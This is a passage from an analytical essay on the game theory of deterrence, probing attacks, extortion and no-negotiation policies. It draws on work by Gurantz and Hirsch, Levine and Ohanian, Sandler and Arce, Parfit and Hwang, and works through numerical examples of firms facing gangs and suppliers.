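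Gurantz and Hirsch (2017), in *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, study a defender that wants to deter a transgression and fears that the challenger will be belligerent later. The challenger values the transgression both for itself and for its military usefulness. A threat to go to war over something minor would normally not be credible. Gurantz and Hirsch show that, under certain conditions, even a very minor transgression works as a test of future belligerence. If the challenger commits it despite the threat, the defender has good reason to fear what comes next and so to fight now. The threat can be credible even if the challenger was initially unlikely to be belligerent. The defender's fear can therefore benefit the defender by making deterrence possible.

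Suppose that only 5 percent of challengers are belligerent. If everyone expects war to follow the smallest trespass, perhaps 80 percent of belligerent challengers will trespass, but only 1 percent of the rest will, by accident or misjudgement. A trespasser is then belligerent with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0095), or 81 percent. If everyone expects the defender to ignore the trespass and 80 percent of both groups commit it, the probability stays at 5 percent. The threat of war is therefore worth carrying out because it deters most challengers who aren't belligerent, so those who still trespass probably are.

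In *First They Came for the Others*, Che, Huang and Lim (2026) find a similar effect when an attacker has two possible victims. The second victim sees an attack on the first and must judge whether it will be next. Each attack reduces the attacker's payoff by *c*. Only the attacker knows what conquering each victim is worth to it, but everyone knows that the first is worth more. If the attacker expects the first victim to surrender, it attacks whenever that victim alone is worth at least *c*. The second victim is in danger only if it is also worth at least *c*.

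Suppose that the two values are the larger and the smaller of two independent draws from between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The chance that the second victim is next is then

(1 − *c*²− 2*c*(1 − *c*))/(1 − *c*²) = (1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*).

At a cost of 0.2 this is two thirds, and at a cost of 0.5 it is one third. So an attack that costs the attacker more looks less like the start of a campaign. An attacker willing to bear a high cost probably had some special reason to want this victim, and fewer attackers would find a second attack worthwhile. A target that takes a very costly demand as proof of wide ambitions may therefore be mistaken.

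Now suppose that the attacker expects both victims to resist together, which reduces its chance of winning to 0.6. With *c* at 0.5, it attacks only if 0.6 times the victims' combined value is at least 1, so that value must be at least 1.67. Neither victim can be worth more than 1, so the second must be worth at least 0.67, which is more than the cost of attacking it. The first attack, which earlier implied a one-in-three danger, now shows that the danger is certain. As in Gurantz and Hirsch's model, a step reveals more when those who take it expect strong resistance.

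However, this kind of evidence is easy to manufacture. Gurantz argues in *Crisis Bargaining and War Initiation Before a Domestic Audience* that governments can bait an adversary into a minor incident and then deceive their own public into authorising a war. They can do this even though such incidents are, under certain conditions, highly informative about an adversary's intentions. When a party that wants a harsh response reports a trespass, the listener should therefore ask how the trespass came about.

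### When waiting reveals more

Levine and Ohanian (2024), in *When to Appease and When to Punish*, reach a different conclusion about how to respond. In their model, a challenger may launch a small *probative attack*, which can reveal how strong the target is. A larger attack may follow. The target can punish either attack, both or neither. It loses something by punishing, and a *strong* target is one that loses little.

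Some challengers are *committed*, meaning they make the small attack whatever the target threatens and then try to stop. Levine and Ohanian call a committed challenger *sincere* if it stops, like a leader who wants only one disputed province, and *hard* if its attack continues. The remaining challengers are *normal* and attack only if they expect to gain.

Suppose that the target loses 1 from the small attack and 5 from the large one, that 40 percent of challengers are committed, and that a quarter of attempts to stop fail. The small attack is worth 0.2 to a normal challenger and the large one is worth 1, so a punishment of 1.2 is enough to keep it from making both. If the target threatens to punish the first attack, it has to punish every committed challenger. If it loses 1 for each unit of punishment it imposes, its average loss from punishing is 0.4 × 1.2, or 0.48. If it threatens to punish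 only the second attack, it has to punish only the committed challengers that don't stop, and the average loss falls to 0.4 × 0.25 × 1.2, or 0.12.

The later threat deters normal challengers just as well. A challenger that planned to take the 0.2 and leave would have a one-in-four chance of failing to get out and losing 1.2, an average loss of 0.3, which exceeds the gain. By waiting, the target loses only a quarter as much, because sincere challengers identify themselves by leaving in the meantime. Levine and Ohanian prove that if there is only one type of target, punishing the first attack is never its best strategy.

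#### Strength, weakness and tolerance

When a target may be either strong or weak, tolerating the first attack can mean different things. In the model, the target announces its punishments before learning which type it is. It can then secretly break this promise, but at a loss, which Levine and Ohanian intend to represent changes in political preferences. Suppose a target loses 1 by breaking its promise, and for each unit of punishment it carries out, a strong target loses 1 and a weak one loses 4. A weak target that keeps its promise to punish a second attack then loses 4 × 0.12, or 0.48, on average. This is less than it would lose by breaking the promise, so both types keep it. Both let the small attack pass, and normal challengers stay away.

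Now suppose that a weak target loses 20 for each unit of punishment it inflicts, and that only one target in ten is strong. A weak target would lose 2.4 on average by keeping its promise, so it breaks the promise. Challengers can't tell the types apart, so a strong target would have to threaten ten times the punishment to make up for the nine that won't punish. It would lose 1.2 on average by carrying out that threat, so it would break its promise too. Deterrence fails, and normal challengers make the small attack to find out which type they face.

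A strong target now has a reason to punish the small attack. A punishment of 0.15 is enough. A weak target would lose 3 by inflicting it, and the most it could save by scaring off normal challengers is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so it gains nothing by imitating a strong target. A strong target loses only 0.15. Normal challengers then try to stop if they have been punished, and go on to the large attack if they haven't.

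| Situation | Who tolerates the small attack | Do normal challengers attack? | What tolerance reveals about the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both types would punish a second attack | Strong and weak | No | Nothing |
| Weak targets would not punish, and strong ones are rare | Only weak | Yes, and they try to stop if punished | That it is weak |
| Nobody punishes anything | Strong and weak | Yes, twice | Nothing |

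Levine and Ohanian describe tolerance in the first row as a sign of strength. This is true of the situation as a whole, since a target can safely wait only if its later punishment is credible. But a challenger in that situation cannot use tolerance to tell a strong target from a weak one, because both behave alike. An outsider who sees only one tolerated attack also cannot tell whether later punishment is certain or will never come.

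Targets may also tolerate an attack for reasons that the model leaves out. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, shows that a state with limited resources and several challengers may have to give way to one so that it keeps enough in reserve to deter the others. Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, points out that a strong party may benefit in war if its opponent wrongly thinks it weak and is taken by surprise, which gives it a reason to hide its strength even when deterrence requires showing it.

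#### What drives the two results apart

The arguments for acting on a small transgression and for waiting rest on different assumptions about who commits it. In the example illustrating Gurantz and Hirsch's argument, almost everyone who trespasses under threat of war is belligerent, so the target has little left to learn. In Levine and Ohanian's model, the challengers that attack despite the threat are all committed, but most of them may be sincere and about to stop. Neither assumption always holds, so a target has to ask what kind of party would take this step knowing the likely response, and whether such parties usually want more.

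Waiting is also less harmful to the target in Levine and Ohanian's model than in Gurantz and Hirsch's, because the small attack doesn't make the challenger stronger, whereas Gurantz and Hirsch's transgression has military value. In the numerical example, the target saves 0.36 on average by waiting. Suppose the small attack also gave the challenger an advantage that made the large attack more damaging, and that punishing at once would take it back. The large attack comes from hard challengers with probability 0.1, so waiting would be worse if the advantage added more than 3.6 to the damage. Whether to wait therefore depends largely on whether the thing conceded is useful to the challenger in the next round. A month's payment to a gang is probably less useful in this way than a mountain pass.

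### Reading historical cases

Levine and Ohanian apply their model to several conflicts. Turkey met almost no response when it invaded Cyprus in 1974, and they call it a sincere challenger because it did not later attack the Greek part of the island or Greece. Russia also met little response when it took Crimea in 2014, but they call it a hard challenger because it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. These labels rely on later events. A government deciding how to respond in 1974 or 2014 would have needed evidence available at the time to tell the two cases apart, and the model takes the proportions of each type as given.

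They also reinterpret Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who accepted Germany's annexation of the Sudetenland in 1938 and declared war when Germany attacked Poland in 1939. In their reading, he was waiting for more information and was committed to punishing a second attack. Other scholars have proposed different motives. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, in the journal *International Security*, rejects the traditional view that Britain naively tried to satisfy Hitler's grievances, and argues that appeasement can have the limited aim of avoiding war in the short term. *When States Appease* (2015) emphasises domestic politics, arguing that Chamberlain wanted to reduce the danger from Germany but faced strong partisan and electoral pressure to spend money at home. Any of these motives could lead someone to tolerate the first move and fight over a later one, so that sequence cannot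 show which of them Chamberlain had.

The conflict between Israel and Hamas is even more open to dispute. Levine and Ohanian interpret the attacks before October 7, 2023 as repeated probes, which Israel punished to show strength. They suggest that Hamas then launched a much larger attack because it wrongly believed that falling American support would restrain Israel. Berman, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Deterrence Through Response Curves*, explain small attacks without any probing. They use detailed incident data to estimate how each side responds to the other's violence, and argue that both sides punish attacks to stay credible, which discourages larger attacks and produces lulls. *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, instead argues that Israel had repeatedly failed to deter Hamas since 2008 because its strategy of gradual punishment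 and strong defences let the weaker side fight a war of attrition.

A long run of small attacks and reprisals fits all three accounts. The accounts differ on what Hamas expected to gain from each attack, and evidence of that would have to come from its planning and internal discussions.

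## The argument for refusing to deal, and the objections

A target usually has to respond long before anyone can read the other side's plans. A firm that sees a 31 percent chance of facing a prober, the figure worked out earlier for a suspicious run of demands, may decide that the safest course is not to deal at all. A *refusal policy* is a standing rule not to negotiate or trade with parties that show signs of probing. The argument for one has five premises:

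1. Every reply to a probe leaks information about the target's concession point.
2. The prober, or somebody else, will use that information against the target.
3. Cutting off contact leaks less than answering some demands and not others.
4. A known refusal policy makes probing unprofitable, so fewer parties try it.
5. The trade that the target gives up is worth less than the exploitation it avoids.

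None of these holds without exceptions, and the exceptions matter most when the other party can do harm without the target's cooperation.

### What a reply gives away

A target can reply without revealing information. As the 20-or-60 example showed, a patient weak target can deal with a prober for years without revealing its type, by replying as a strong target would.

But pooling requires a lot of refusing. If the least willing target would pay at most 20, a firm with a concession point of 60 has to refuse every demand above 20. If some targets would pay nothing, the firm has to refuse every demand, so pooling amounts to a refusal policy. A single payment of 40 in a bad week is also enough to undo the pooling, because it shows that the firm's concession point is above 20. The premise is therefore roughly right for any target that is not prepared to answer as the least willing target would.

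Other potential threateners may also learn from the target's reply. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, describe a model in which terrorists use a government's past concessions to estimate what it will concede next. The effect may be large. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated that terrorists' negotiation successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that meeting a demand for $10,000 may cost the target far more than $10,000 if it invites other threateners.

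Some targets, however, gain by revealing their concession points. A fuel supplier might have costs of 10 and split the gain from trade evenly with each customer. It would charge 35 to a firm that it knew valued the fuel at 60, but only 15 to a firm that it knew valued the fuel at 20. The firm with the lower valuation therefore gains by opening its books. Once firms with low valuations open their books, the supplier will suspect that a firm that keeps its books closed has a high valuation, so refusing to disclose also reveals information.

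### When a refusal is informative

Computer scientists faced this problem when they tried to protect databases. An *auditor* is a program that answers each question about the data unless the answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal a secret value. Shmatikov's course slides, *Query Auditing*, present two examples from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim in which the auditor's refusals reveal the secrets.

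In one example, a user asks for the sum of three secret numbers and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest, and the auditor refuses because the answer would reveal a secret value. The answer would do so only if all three numbers were 5, so the user can infer from the refusal that they are.

In the other example, the numbers lie between 0 and 100, and the auditor must keep the user from learning any of them to within 1. It refuses to give the sum of the first two, which means that both are very close to 0 or both are very close to 100. It then gives the sum of the second and third as 50, so the second can't be close to 100. The user now knows that the first two numbers are at most 1 and that the third is between 49 and 50.

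An auditor can avoid this by basing each decision to refuse or answer only on the questions and answers the user has already seen. The user could have predicted such a refusal, so learns nothing from it. But the auditor must refuse more often. For example, after giving the sum, it must withhold the largest number even when the three numbers are 3, 5 and 7.

A firm that haggles freely at 30 and 40 but stops returning calls at 55 makes the first auditor's mistake. To reveal nothing about its limit, the firm should base its decision to cut off contact on things the prober can see, such as the prober's own series of demands, and not on how close those demands come to the limit.

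A firm's decision to adopt a refusal policy can also reveal information. Vulnerable firms have the most to fear from probing, so perhaps 80 percent of firms with a concession point of 60 adopt one, but only 20 percent of firms with a concession point of 20. If the two types are equally common, a threatener that learns that a firm has a policy should put the chance that the firm is weak at 80 percent. Learning whether a firm has a policy gives the threatener 0.28 bits on average, compared with one bit from a demand that separates the types. Cutting off contact therefore reveals less, but it reveals nothing only if strong firms adopt the policy as often as weak ones. A law or industry rule that binds every firm would achieve this.

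### Refusing someone who can still do harm

The fuel supplier has little use for the firm's concession point once the firm has stopped buying fuel. But the man who threatens the van can burn it whether or not the firm talks to him. He will treat silence as a refusal, so cutting off contact amounts to refusing every future demand.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the firm does better to refuse only if he gives up after at most three fires. Paying 20 a month forever costs it 200 in today's terms. If it refuses and he burns a van each month, the losses come to 163 after three fires and 206 after four.

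The forum post *Extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters* argues that an extortionist's persistence depends on who else is watching. An extortionist with twenty targets, like the gang that visited ten firms in turn, can punish one refusal to keep the other nineteen paying, and may even hope that somebody refuses. If a fire costs a gang 20 and persuades each of nineteen firms to pay 25 a month instead of 20, the gang gains 95 every month. One firm's reputation for never paying does not protect it, because the gang sets the fire to influence the other firms.

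In trade, the audience has the opposite effect. The post calls threats to break off a mutually beneficial deal *brinkmanship*. A bargainer that carries out such a threat to prove its toughness makes other partners wary, and they offer it fewer and worse deals. A target can therefore refuse harsh terms with less fear that the partner will break off the deal to impress others.

The post sorts cases of extortion by the number of parties on each side:

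| | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| One threatener | No clear default, as between the superpowers in the Cold War | Extortion works, because punishing one target frightens the rest |
| Many threateners | Refusal works, because giving in would attract more threats | Several outcomes can be stable |

The post's example of one target facing many threateners is a government that refuses to negotiate with terrorists. According to the post, these threateners have little reason to carry out their threats because they have no other targets to impress. But they may want to influence people who aren't targets. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) points out that kidnappers gained publicity, caused alarm and threw governments into crisis even when nobody met their demands.

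There is also sometimes no clear line between leaving a trade partner and resisting an extortionist. In the discussion below the post, a reader asks about a dominant retailer that buys only from suppliers with cut-rate prices. The reply calls this closer to extortion, because a small supplier with only one possible buyer must sell or close. Compared with no contact, the retailer is still only refusing to trade. But the supplier's outside option is so poor that a refusal policy would protect it no better than silence protects the van.

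### When a known policy deters

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself in advance not to negotiate. In their game, the government first chooses how much to spend on protection, which affects how often hostage missions fail before the terrorists can make a demand. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. As Sandler and Arce explain, a pledge not to negotiate prevents attacks only under four conditions:

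- The terrorists believe the pledge.
- Neither side lacks relevant information. In particular, the government knows beforehand how much it would lose by refusing.
- The terrorists gain only if they win concessions.
- The government spends enough on protection to stop missions from succeeding.

Sandler and Arce consider all four doubtful in practice. The condition about gains is perhaps the most important, because no pledge can make up for its failure. Suppose a mission costs a group 10 and captures a hostage half the time, and a concession is worth 100. If a refusal brings the group nothing, it will attack only if it expects more than a 20 percent chance of a concession after a capture, so a credible pledge stops it. If the publicity from a refused demand is worth 30, the group will attack even when it is certain of refusal, because the mission still brings in 15 on average.

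Brandt and colleagues found that successful negotiations encourage kidnapping, while New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports no clear evidence that the US refusal policy makes Americans less frequent targets. These findings can both be true if concessions attract kidnappers who want money or prisoners, while refusals do little to discourage those who want attention.

#### Threateners who ignore the policy

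Deterrence also requires the threatener to take the target's policy into account. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an essay on how AI systems might bargain, says this is not guaranteed. A target that commits to refusing unfair demands is trying not to let the other side's behaviour influence it. The threatener has the same incentive to ignore the target's policy when making its demand, hoping the target will adapt.

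The delivery firm's case shows how both sides can end up worse off. The threatener demands 40 to spare a van worth 60 to the firm, and each fire costs him 20. If he threatens firms regardless of their policy, he still makes money as long as fewer than two thirds of them refuse. A firm that always refuses does better than one that always pays 40 as long as fewer than two thirds of threateners ignore its policy and the rest leave it alone. If the threatener thinks that half of firms refuse, and the firm thinks that half of threateners ignore its policy, both have good reason not to back down, and the van burns even though both would have preferred almost any settlement.

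Experience may correct these beliefs. A threatener who keeps burning vans without getting paid should learn that more firms refuse than he thought, or run out of money. But according to the essay, parties who have dealt with different kinds of opponents may have learned different lessons, and they may reach a dangerous dispute before they have learned enough. Better information about the other side's rule doesn't settle who gives in either. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers two parties that can read each other's decision procedures completely. The target might commit to refusing, so that the threatener gives up, but the threatener might equally commit to punishing, so that the target pays.

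Other threateners only pretend to be unresponsive. A gang could send a collector who has no authority to bargain and tell the firm that arguing with him is pointless. The firm should focus on the gang that chose to send him. If gangs use collectors because firms give in to them, refusing to pay a collector can still discourage the practice. This does not work against someone who really cannot respond, such as a man too drunk to understand the firm's policy. The firm should then limit the damage from that encounter, though it may find it hard to tell whether he is pretending.

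### The policy and the single act

Even a government that sincerely intends to refuse may change its mind when someone takes an important enough hostage. Sandler and Arce call the no-negotiation policy *time-inconsistent* because the best rule to announce beforehand may not be the best one to follow later. They cite the Reagan administration's exchange of arms for hostages in 1985–86 and Israel's readiness to trade prisoners for schoolchildren in 1974.

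Parfit (2001) gives an extreme case in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. Two people who can see each other's intentions are stranded on a desert island. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, and the other's only defence is to become someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut.

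Parfit was arguing against the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. Parfit thought it could be rational to become a threat-ignorer and still irrational to die rather than give up a coconut. Gauthier later restricted his view to cases where the agent still has reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made their life go better. Parfit replied with a case where the disposition once saved the islander's life and a rescue party has just landed. On Gauthier's revised view, the islander should still refuse, even though the danger of enslavement is almost over.

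*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, another forum post, retells the story with characters called Tom and Joe. Joe takes a pill that makes him visibly disposed to ignore threats, and Tom leaves him alone until a mental glitch makes Tom threaten him again. The post draws the same distinction between whether a disposition is good to have and whether it is good to act on.

Defenders of choosing by policy reply that a threatener may decide whether to make a threat based on a prediction of what the target will do. *Factors of extortion scenarios* explains that some decision theories take this into account. If being disposed to refuse makes threats sufficiently less likely, these theories recommend refusing, even when the target would do better to give in once the threat has arrived. On this view, the explosion is an unlucky result of a policy that prevented many other threats.

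The reply is strongest when the threatener looked at the target's disposition before deciding whether to threaten. It is weaker in Parfit's example, because the bomber made the threat during a lapse that the disposition did nothing to prevent. The practical disagreement is also limited, since Parfit agrees that the islander should acquire the disposition if that is the best protection. He denies only that acting on it must be rational.

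Much of the conflict between policy and act disappears once the delivery firm counts the later consequences. Suppose a known refusal policy keeps threateners away, but after a single public payment the firm would have to pay 20 every month. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, giving in once would cost it 200 in total, including the first payment. If somebody threatens a van worth 60, refusing is therefore the better single act as well as the better policy.

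If somebody threatens the depot, which is worth 600, the firm does better to pay, even though paying ends its protection. If the payment could stay secret forever, the firm would also do better to pay 20 for the van. A threatener that understands this will threaten the depot or offer to keep the payment secret. The firm would like to rule out both exceptions in advance, for example by giving its managers no power to pay. Sandler and Arce suggest a constitutional amendment or a costly punishment for governments that break their pledge. Such measures make the policy more credible but its rare failures more damaging.

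Parfit's rescue party suggests another exception the firm could add to its rule without weakening it much. A firm about to close has no later threats to prevent, so it gains nothing by refusing to deal and losing its last van. But threateners may then wait for the closing date, as in the games with a known last round.

### Treisman's case for appeasing some challengers

A target may also lack the resources to refuse every challenger, which is why Treisman argues, as mentioned earlier, for giving way to one in order to deter the rest.

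For example, a state might have reserves of 100, and fighting any challenger would use up 60. One challenger demands something worth 10, and another is waiting to demand something worth 40. If the state fights over the smaller demand, it saves 10 but has too little left to fight again, so it loses 40 to the second challenger. If it gives up the 10, it still has enough left to fight over the 40, so the second challenger has reason to stay away.

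The usual argument for firmness is that fighting the first challenger will deter the second. This holds if the second challenger doubts the state's will to fight, but not if it can see that the state has exhausted its reserves. Giving way makes more sense when challengers already know that the state would fight for something important, and when the concession would not make the first challenger much stronger. Similarly, a delivery firm that uses its only spare van to defy a gang that wants 10 may be unable to defy one that wants 40.

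This objection counts against refusing everybody, but it doesn't justify conceding to everyone who makes a demand. A target that sometimes concedes has to choose which challengers to concede to, and a prober will try to look like the kind it is best to appease.

### Why a rule against all threats blocks haggling

The simple rule of never responding to any threat would, if a target applied it literally, stop much ordinary trade. Suppose fuel costs the supplier 10 and is worth 60 to the firm, so any price in between benefits both. If the supplier insists on at least 40 and the firm insists on paying no more than 30, each is threatening to walk away. If neither responds to threats, they don't trade and lose a combined gain of 50.

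A rule against unfair offers does not avoid the problem. *Extortion beats brinksmanship but the audience matters* notes that refusing an unfair deal is itself a threat to stop the deal. The post says that a target should avoid too strict a standard if the parties have different ideas of fairness. A target could also accept unfair offers with a set probability, one of the milder responses considered later.

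The no-contact baseline limits the rule better, because a target can refuse extortion on principle and still haggle with anyone whose only threat is to leave. The rule must still allow for harms that the other party would inflict for its own reasons. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests defining the default as what a party would do if it were just pursuing its own interests. A landlord who will evict a tenant for not paying rent usually wants the flat back for someone who will pay, so the tenant cannot make eviction pointless by refusing to respond to threats.

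### The break-even rule

For a trade partner that may be a prober, the target can weigh the trade lost against the exploitation avoided. Let *p* be the probability that the counterparty is a prober, *L* the expected loss from dealing with a prober, and *G* the expected gain from trading with an ordinary bargainer. Both amounts are relative to having no contact. The target should refuse when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

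This means that *L*/*G* must be greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, the odds against facing a prober. In the earlier example, 80 probers and 180 ordinary bargainers showed the suspicious pattern, so the loss has to exceed 180/80, or 2.25, times the gain. The threshold changes quickly with the base rate:

| Share of probers among all counterparties | Chance of a prober if the pattern appears | Refuse if the loss exceeds the gain by a factor of |
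|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 24.75 |
| 5% | 17% | 4.75 |
| 10% | 31% | 2.25 |
| 20% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.25 |

*L* is easy to overestimate. A supplier that learns fuel is worth 60 to the firm can raise the price to 60 and take the whole gain from trade. But the firm is then no worse off than if it had never dealt with the supplier, and it can still refuse a price of 61. In this simple case *L* is zero, and the firm has no reason to refuse to deal, however strong its suspicions.

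The loss is positive if dealing with the prober leaves the firm worse off than no contact would have. For example, the supplier might pass the information on, or the firm might install tanks that only this supplier can fill. Suppose an ordinary supplier would leave the firm a gain of 20 a month. If there is a 31 percent chance that the supplier is a prober, the loss would have to exceed about 45 a month to justify refusing. If a prober's information led four other suppliers to charge the firm 5 more each a month, the loss would be 20 a month, so the firm should keep dealing.

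The rule has little use in pure extortion because there is no ordinary gain from trade to protect. The firm loses from the van threat whether or not the man is a prober, so it has to directly compare its losses from paying and from refusing.

#### How much deterrence adds

The break-even rule covers a single decision and leaves out how a known policy affects who approaches the target. That effect is modest in the example. Among 1,000 counterparties, refusing everyone who shows the pattern avoids 80 losses and gives up 180 gains, so the threshold is 2.25. If the policy also deters half of the 100 probers, it prevents another 10 losses, from probers who would have escaped detection. The target then avoids 90 losses for the same 180 lost gains, and the threshold falls to 2.

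Deterrence adds little here because the target was already refusing most probers. Deterring probers would matter more if the target could not recognise them, but then a policy of refusing them would give them less reason to stay away.

Probers may also respond by hiding the pattern instead of leaving. If only 30 of the 100 still show it, the policy avoids 30 losses for the same 180 lost gains, and the threshold rises to 6. Ordinary bargainers can adapt too. If half of the 180 avoid suspicion by explaining their rising costs, while probers behave as before, the threshold falls from 2.25 to 1.125. A target that publishes its rule therefore needs to know which group will find it easier to change. Real invoices may help honest suppliers, but a prober can sometimes find a convincing excuse.

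### Good alternative partners

A target gives up less by refusing if it can trade with someone else. Let *A* be what the target expects to gain from its best alternative, and suppose that it can choose only one partner and cannot switch later. It should refuse the suspected prober when

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* < *A*.

With the same 80 probers and 180 ordinary bargainers, this means refusing when *L* is greater than 2.25*G* − 3.25*A*. If an ordinary supplier would bring the firm a gain of 20 a month, the threshold falls as the alternative improves:

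| Expected gain from the alternative | Refuse if the expected loss from a prober exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 5 | 28.75 |
| 10 | 12.5 |
| 13.85 or more | 0 |

With an alternative worth 14, the firm should leave the suspected prober even if a prober would do it no harm, because the suspicion alone makes the deal less attractive than the alternative. For the same reason, a buyer with many possible suppliers can be much quicker to take offence than a buyer with only one.

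If the firm picks a new supplier from the whole market, there is a 10 percent chance that the new one is also a prober. Suppose that both *G* and *L* are 20 with any supplier. The new supplier is then worth 16 on average, compared with 7.7 for the suspected one, so switching is worthwhile only if it costs less than 8.3 a month. If the firm can switch later without much loss, it can also deal with the current supplier for a while and see how it behaves.

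### Shared blacklists

Firms that share information about the threats they receive can recognise a prober sooner. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that potential targets could form coalitions to punish threateners. In a mild version, members would share a blacklist of suspected probers and refuse to deal with them.

Ten firms might each see the suspicious pattern in 80 percent of probers and 20 percent of ordinary suppliers. If one complaint puts a supplier on the blacklist, an ordinary supplier that deals with all ten firms has an 89 percent chance of being listed. If at least five firms must complain, that chance falls to about 3 percent, while more than 99 percent of probers are still listed. If 10 percent of suppliers are probers, a supplier listed under the five-complaint rule has a 77 percent chance of being a prober, compared with 31 percent for one that a single firm suspects.

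This improvement depends on the ten firms judging independently. If the first complaint persuades the others to complain, or if all ten misunderstand the same rise in fuel prices, five complaints may be little better evidence than one. A rival could also organise false complaints. An innocent supplier would then lose ten customers instead of one, so a shared list needs a higher standard of proof than a private suspicion does, and a way to appeal.

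A blacklist also increases what a prober can lose. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares threatening one person with threatening ten people who each have a tenth of that person's wealth. If the ten act separately, a threatener can target them one at a time. If they retaliate together, the threatener has less to gain from each but just as much to lose. The post also notes that each potential target would rather leave it to the others to deter threats. For example, a firm can benefit from the blacklist's reputation while quietly buying cheap fuel from a supplier on it.

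Sandler and Arce describe a similar problem among governments. Some have let a terrorist group operate on their territory as long as its attacks do not harm the host country. These arrangements undermine other countries' efforts to retaliate, although all the countries might do better if none made them. Sharing intelligence does not remove this conflict. If countries share it but set their defences separately, each can use it to divert attacks to the others, and they may spend more without becoming safer. Similarly, if firms share warnings about a gang, each could respond by moving its vans to a guarded yard, diverting the gang to a neighbour.

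The list can also reveal information about a member's concession point to anyone who reads it, for example by recording that a supplier demanded 50 and the member paid. Members can reduce this risk by recording how the supplier behaved but not how they responded.

Exclusion may also make a party more dangerous if it has other ways to do harm. The prospect of future trade gives a party a reason not to make threats. A supplier that no member will ever deal with again no longer has that reason, and if it can damage the members' vans, it may turn from overcharging to extortion. A time limit on exclusion would leave it some reason not to make threats.

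## Responses short of refusal

A target can keep dealing with a suspected prober but change how it responds. It can announce a limit, negotiate under a third party's rules, refuse some demands at random or disguise its own offers. It can also bargain as before but arrange for a failed negotiation to do less damage.

### Announced limits

In Hwang's basic model, the union cannot hide its type by insisting on 20, because an employer that could never afford 20 would keep offering 12 until a weak union believed it. In an extended model, the union can publicly announce a threshold before the first offer. It then rejects every lower offer without seeing it. The union can abandon the threshold in any later year but can never set a new one.

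In the earlier example, a weak union would work for 10, and the others for 18 or 20. The work is worth 40 to the employer with probability 0.2, and 14 otherwise. In the equilibrium with thresholds, all three types of union announce 40 and never change it. An employer that values the work at 40 pays 40 every year, while one that values it at 14 gets no agreement. The employer never learns which type of union it faces, and could not use the knowledge anyway, because the union would not read a lower offer. With a discount factor of 0.75, a weak union can expect the following:

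| Situation | Wage if the work is worth 40 | Wage if the work is worth 14 | Weak union's expected total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 40 | 40 | No agreement | 24 |
| Threshold of 14 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| No threshold, honest employer | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| No threshold, employer probes | 16 once, then 10 | 16 once, then 10 | 6 |

Only the weak union is tempted to announce 14, since the others would not work for so little. A threshold of 14 brings it 4 a year for certain, while 40 brings it 30 a year with probability 0.2, or 6 on average. The high threshold therefore pays as long as the chance that the employer can afford 40 is at least 4/30, about 13 percent.

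The ban on resetting the threshold is essential because without it, an employer that valued the work at 40 might hold out for a lower threshold. After a year without an offer of 40, the union knows that the work is worth only 14 to the employer and would like to lower its threshold to 14. Under the ban, it can only drop the threshold altogether, and the employer would then offer 10, which is no gain even for a weak union. Hwang defends this assumption with the example of a union leader who says she has no authority to accept less than $10 an hour. If she returns the next day asking for $9, the firm will conclude that she was bargaining all along and will not believe her next limit either.

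Much of the union's gain comes from bargaining power rather than secrecy. Without a threshold, the employer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. A threshold lets the union in effect set the wage and take the whole gain from the deal. An employer that pays 40 for work worth 40 gains nothing by agreeing. If it has already committed to paying no more than 20, its commitment and the union's rule out any deal, as in Schelling's house sale. Even when everything goes to plan, the union in this example gets no agreement four times out of five.

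Hwang therefore advises choosing a precondition that the other side will probably accept, such as a return to the status quo, and refusing to discuss anything else until it does. This refusal is hard to maintain. Before renewing direct talks with Israel during the Obama administration, the Palestinian president Mahmoud Abbas asked for a total settlement freeze, talks based on the 1967 lines and the release of 104 Palestinians. He was already bargaining over these preconditions when he suspended a campaign at the United Nations in return for the release of some prisoners, and the talks later failed.

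A threshold also does little against extortion, since the man who threatens the delivery firm can burn the van whatever limit it announces.

### Rules that a third party enforces

Buron and colleagues propose three rules for limiting what a curious agent can learn. First, a trusted third party collects both sides' price limits and lets them negotiate only if a deal is possible. Second, the third party caps the number of proposals and passes them on simultaneously, so that neither side gains by making the last one. Third, if the talks fail, it enforces a trade on the worst terms each side said it would accept. If the firm said it would pay up to 60 for fuel and the supplier said it would accept 10, the firm pays 60, the supplier receives 10, and the community keeps the other 50. Both would prefer any price in between, so neither gains by prolonging the talks and then walking away.

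The simulations used a cap of 500 proposals, which was the best setting for secretive agents. Compared with ordinary bargaining, the rules changed the agents' average welfare as follows:

| Type of agent | Matching alone | Cap alone | All three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurious | Doubles | Falls by 10% | Quadruples |
| Curious | Falls by a sixth | Falls by 10% against uncurious agents, rises by 10% against secretive ones | Falls by a sixth |
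| Secretive | Turns a loss into a gain of about the same size | Reduces the loss by 9% | Turns the loss into a gain about three times as large |

The cap does little by itself. It makes more negotiations end without a deal, and a curious agent still keeps what it has learned. Matching helps more because it prevents talks that could only have leaked information.

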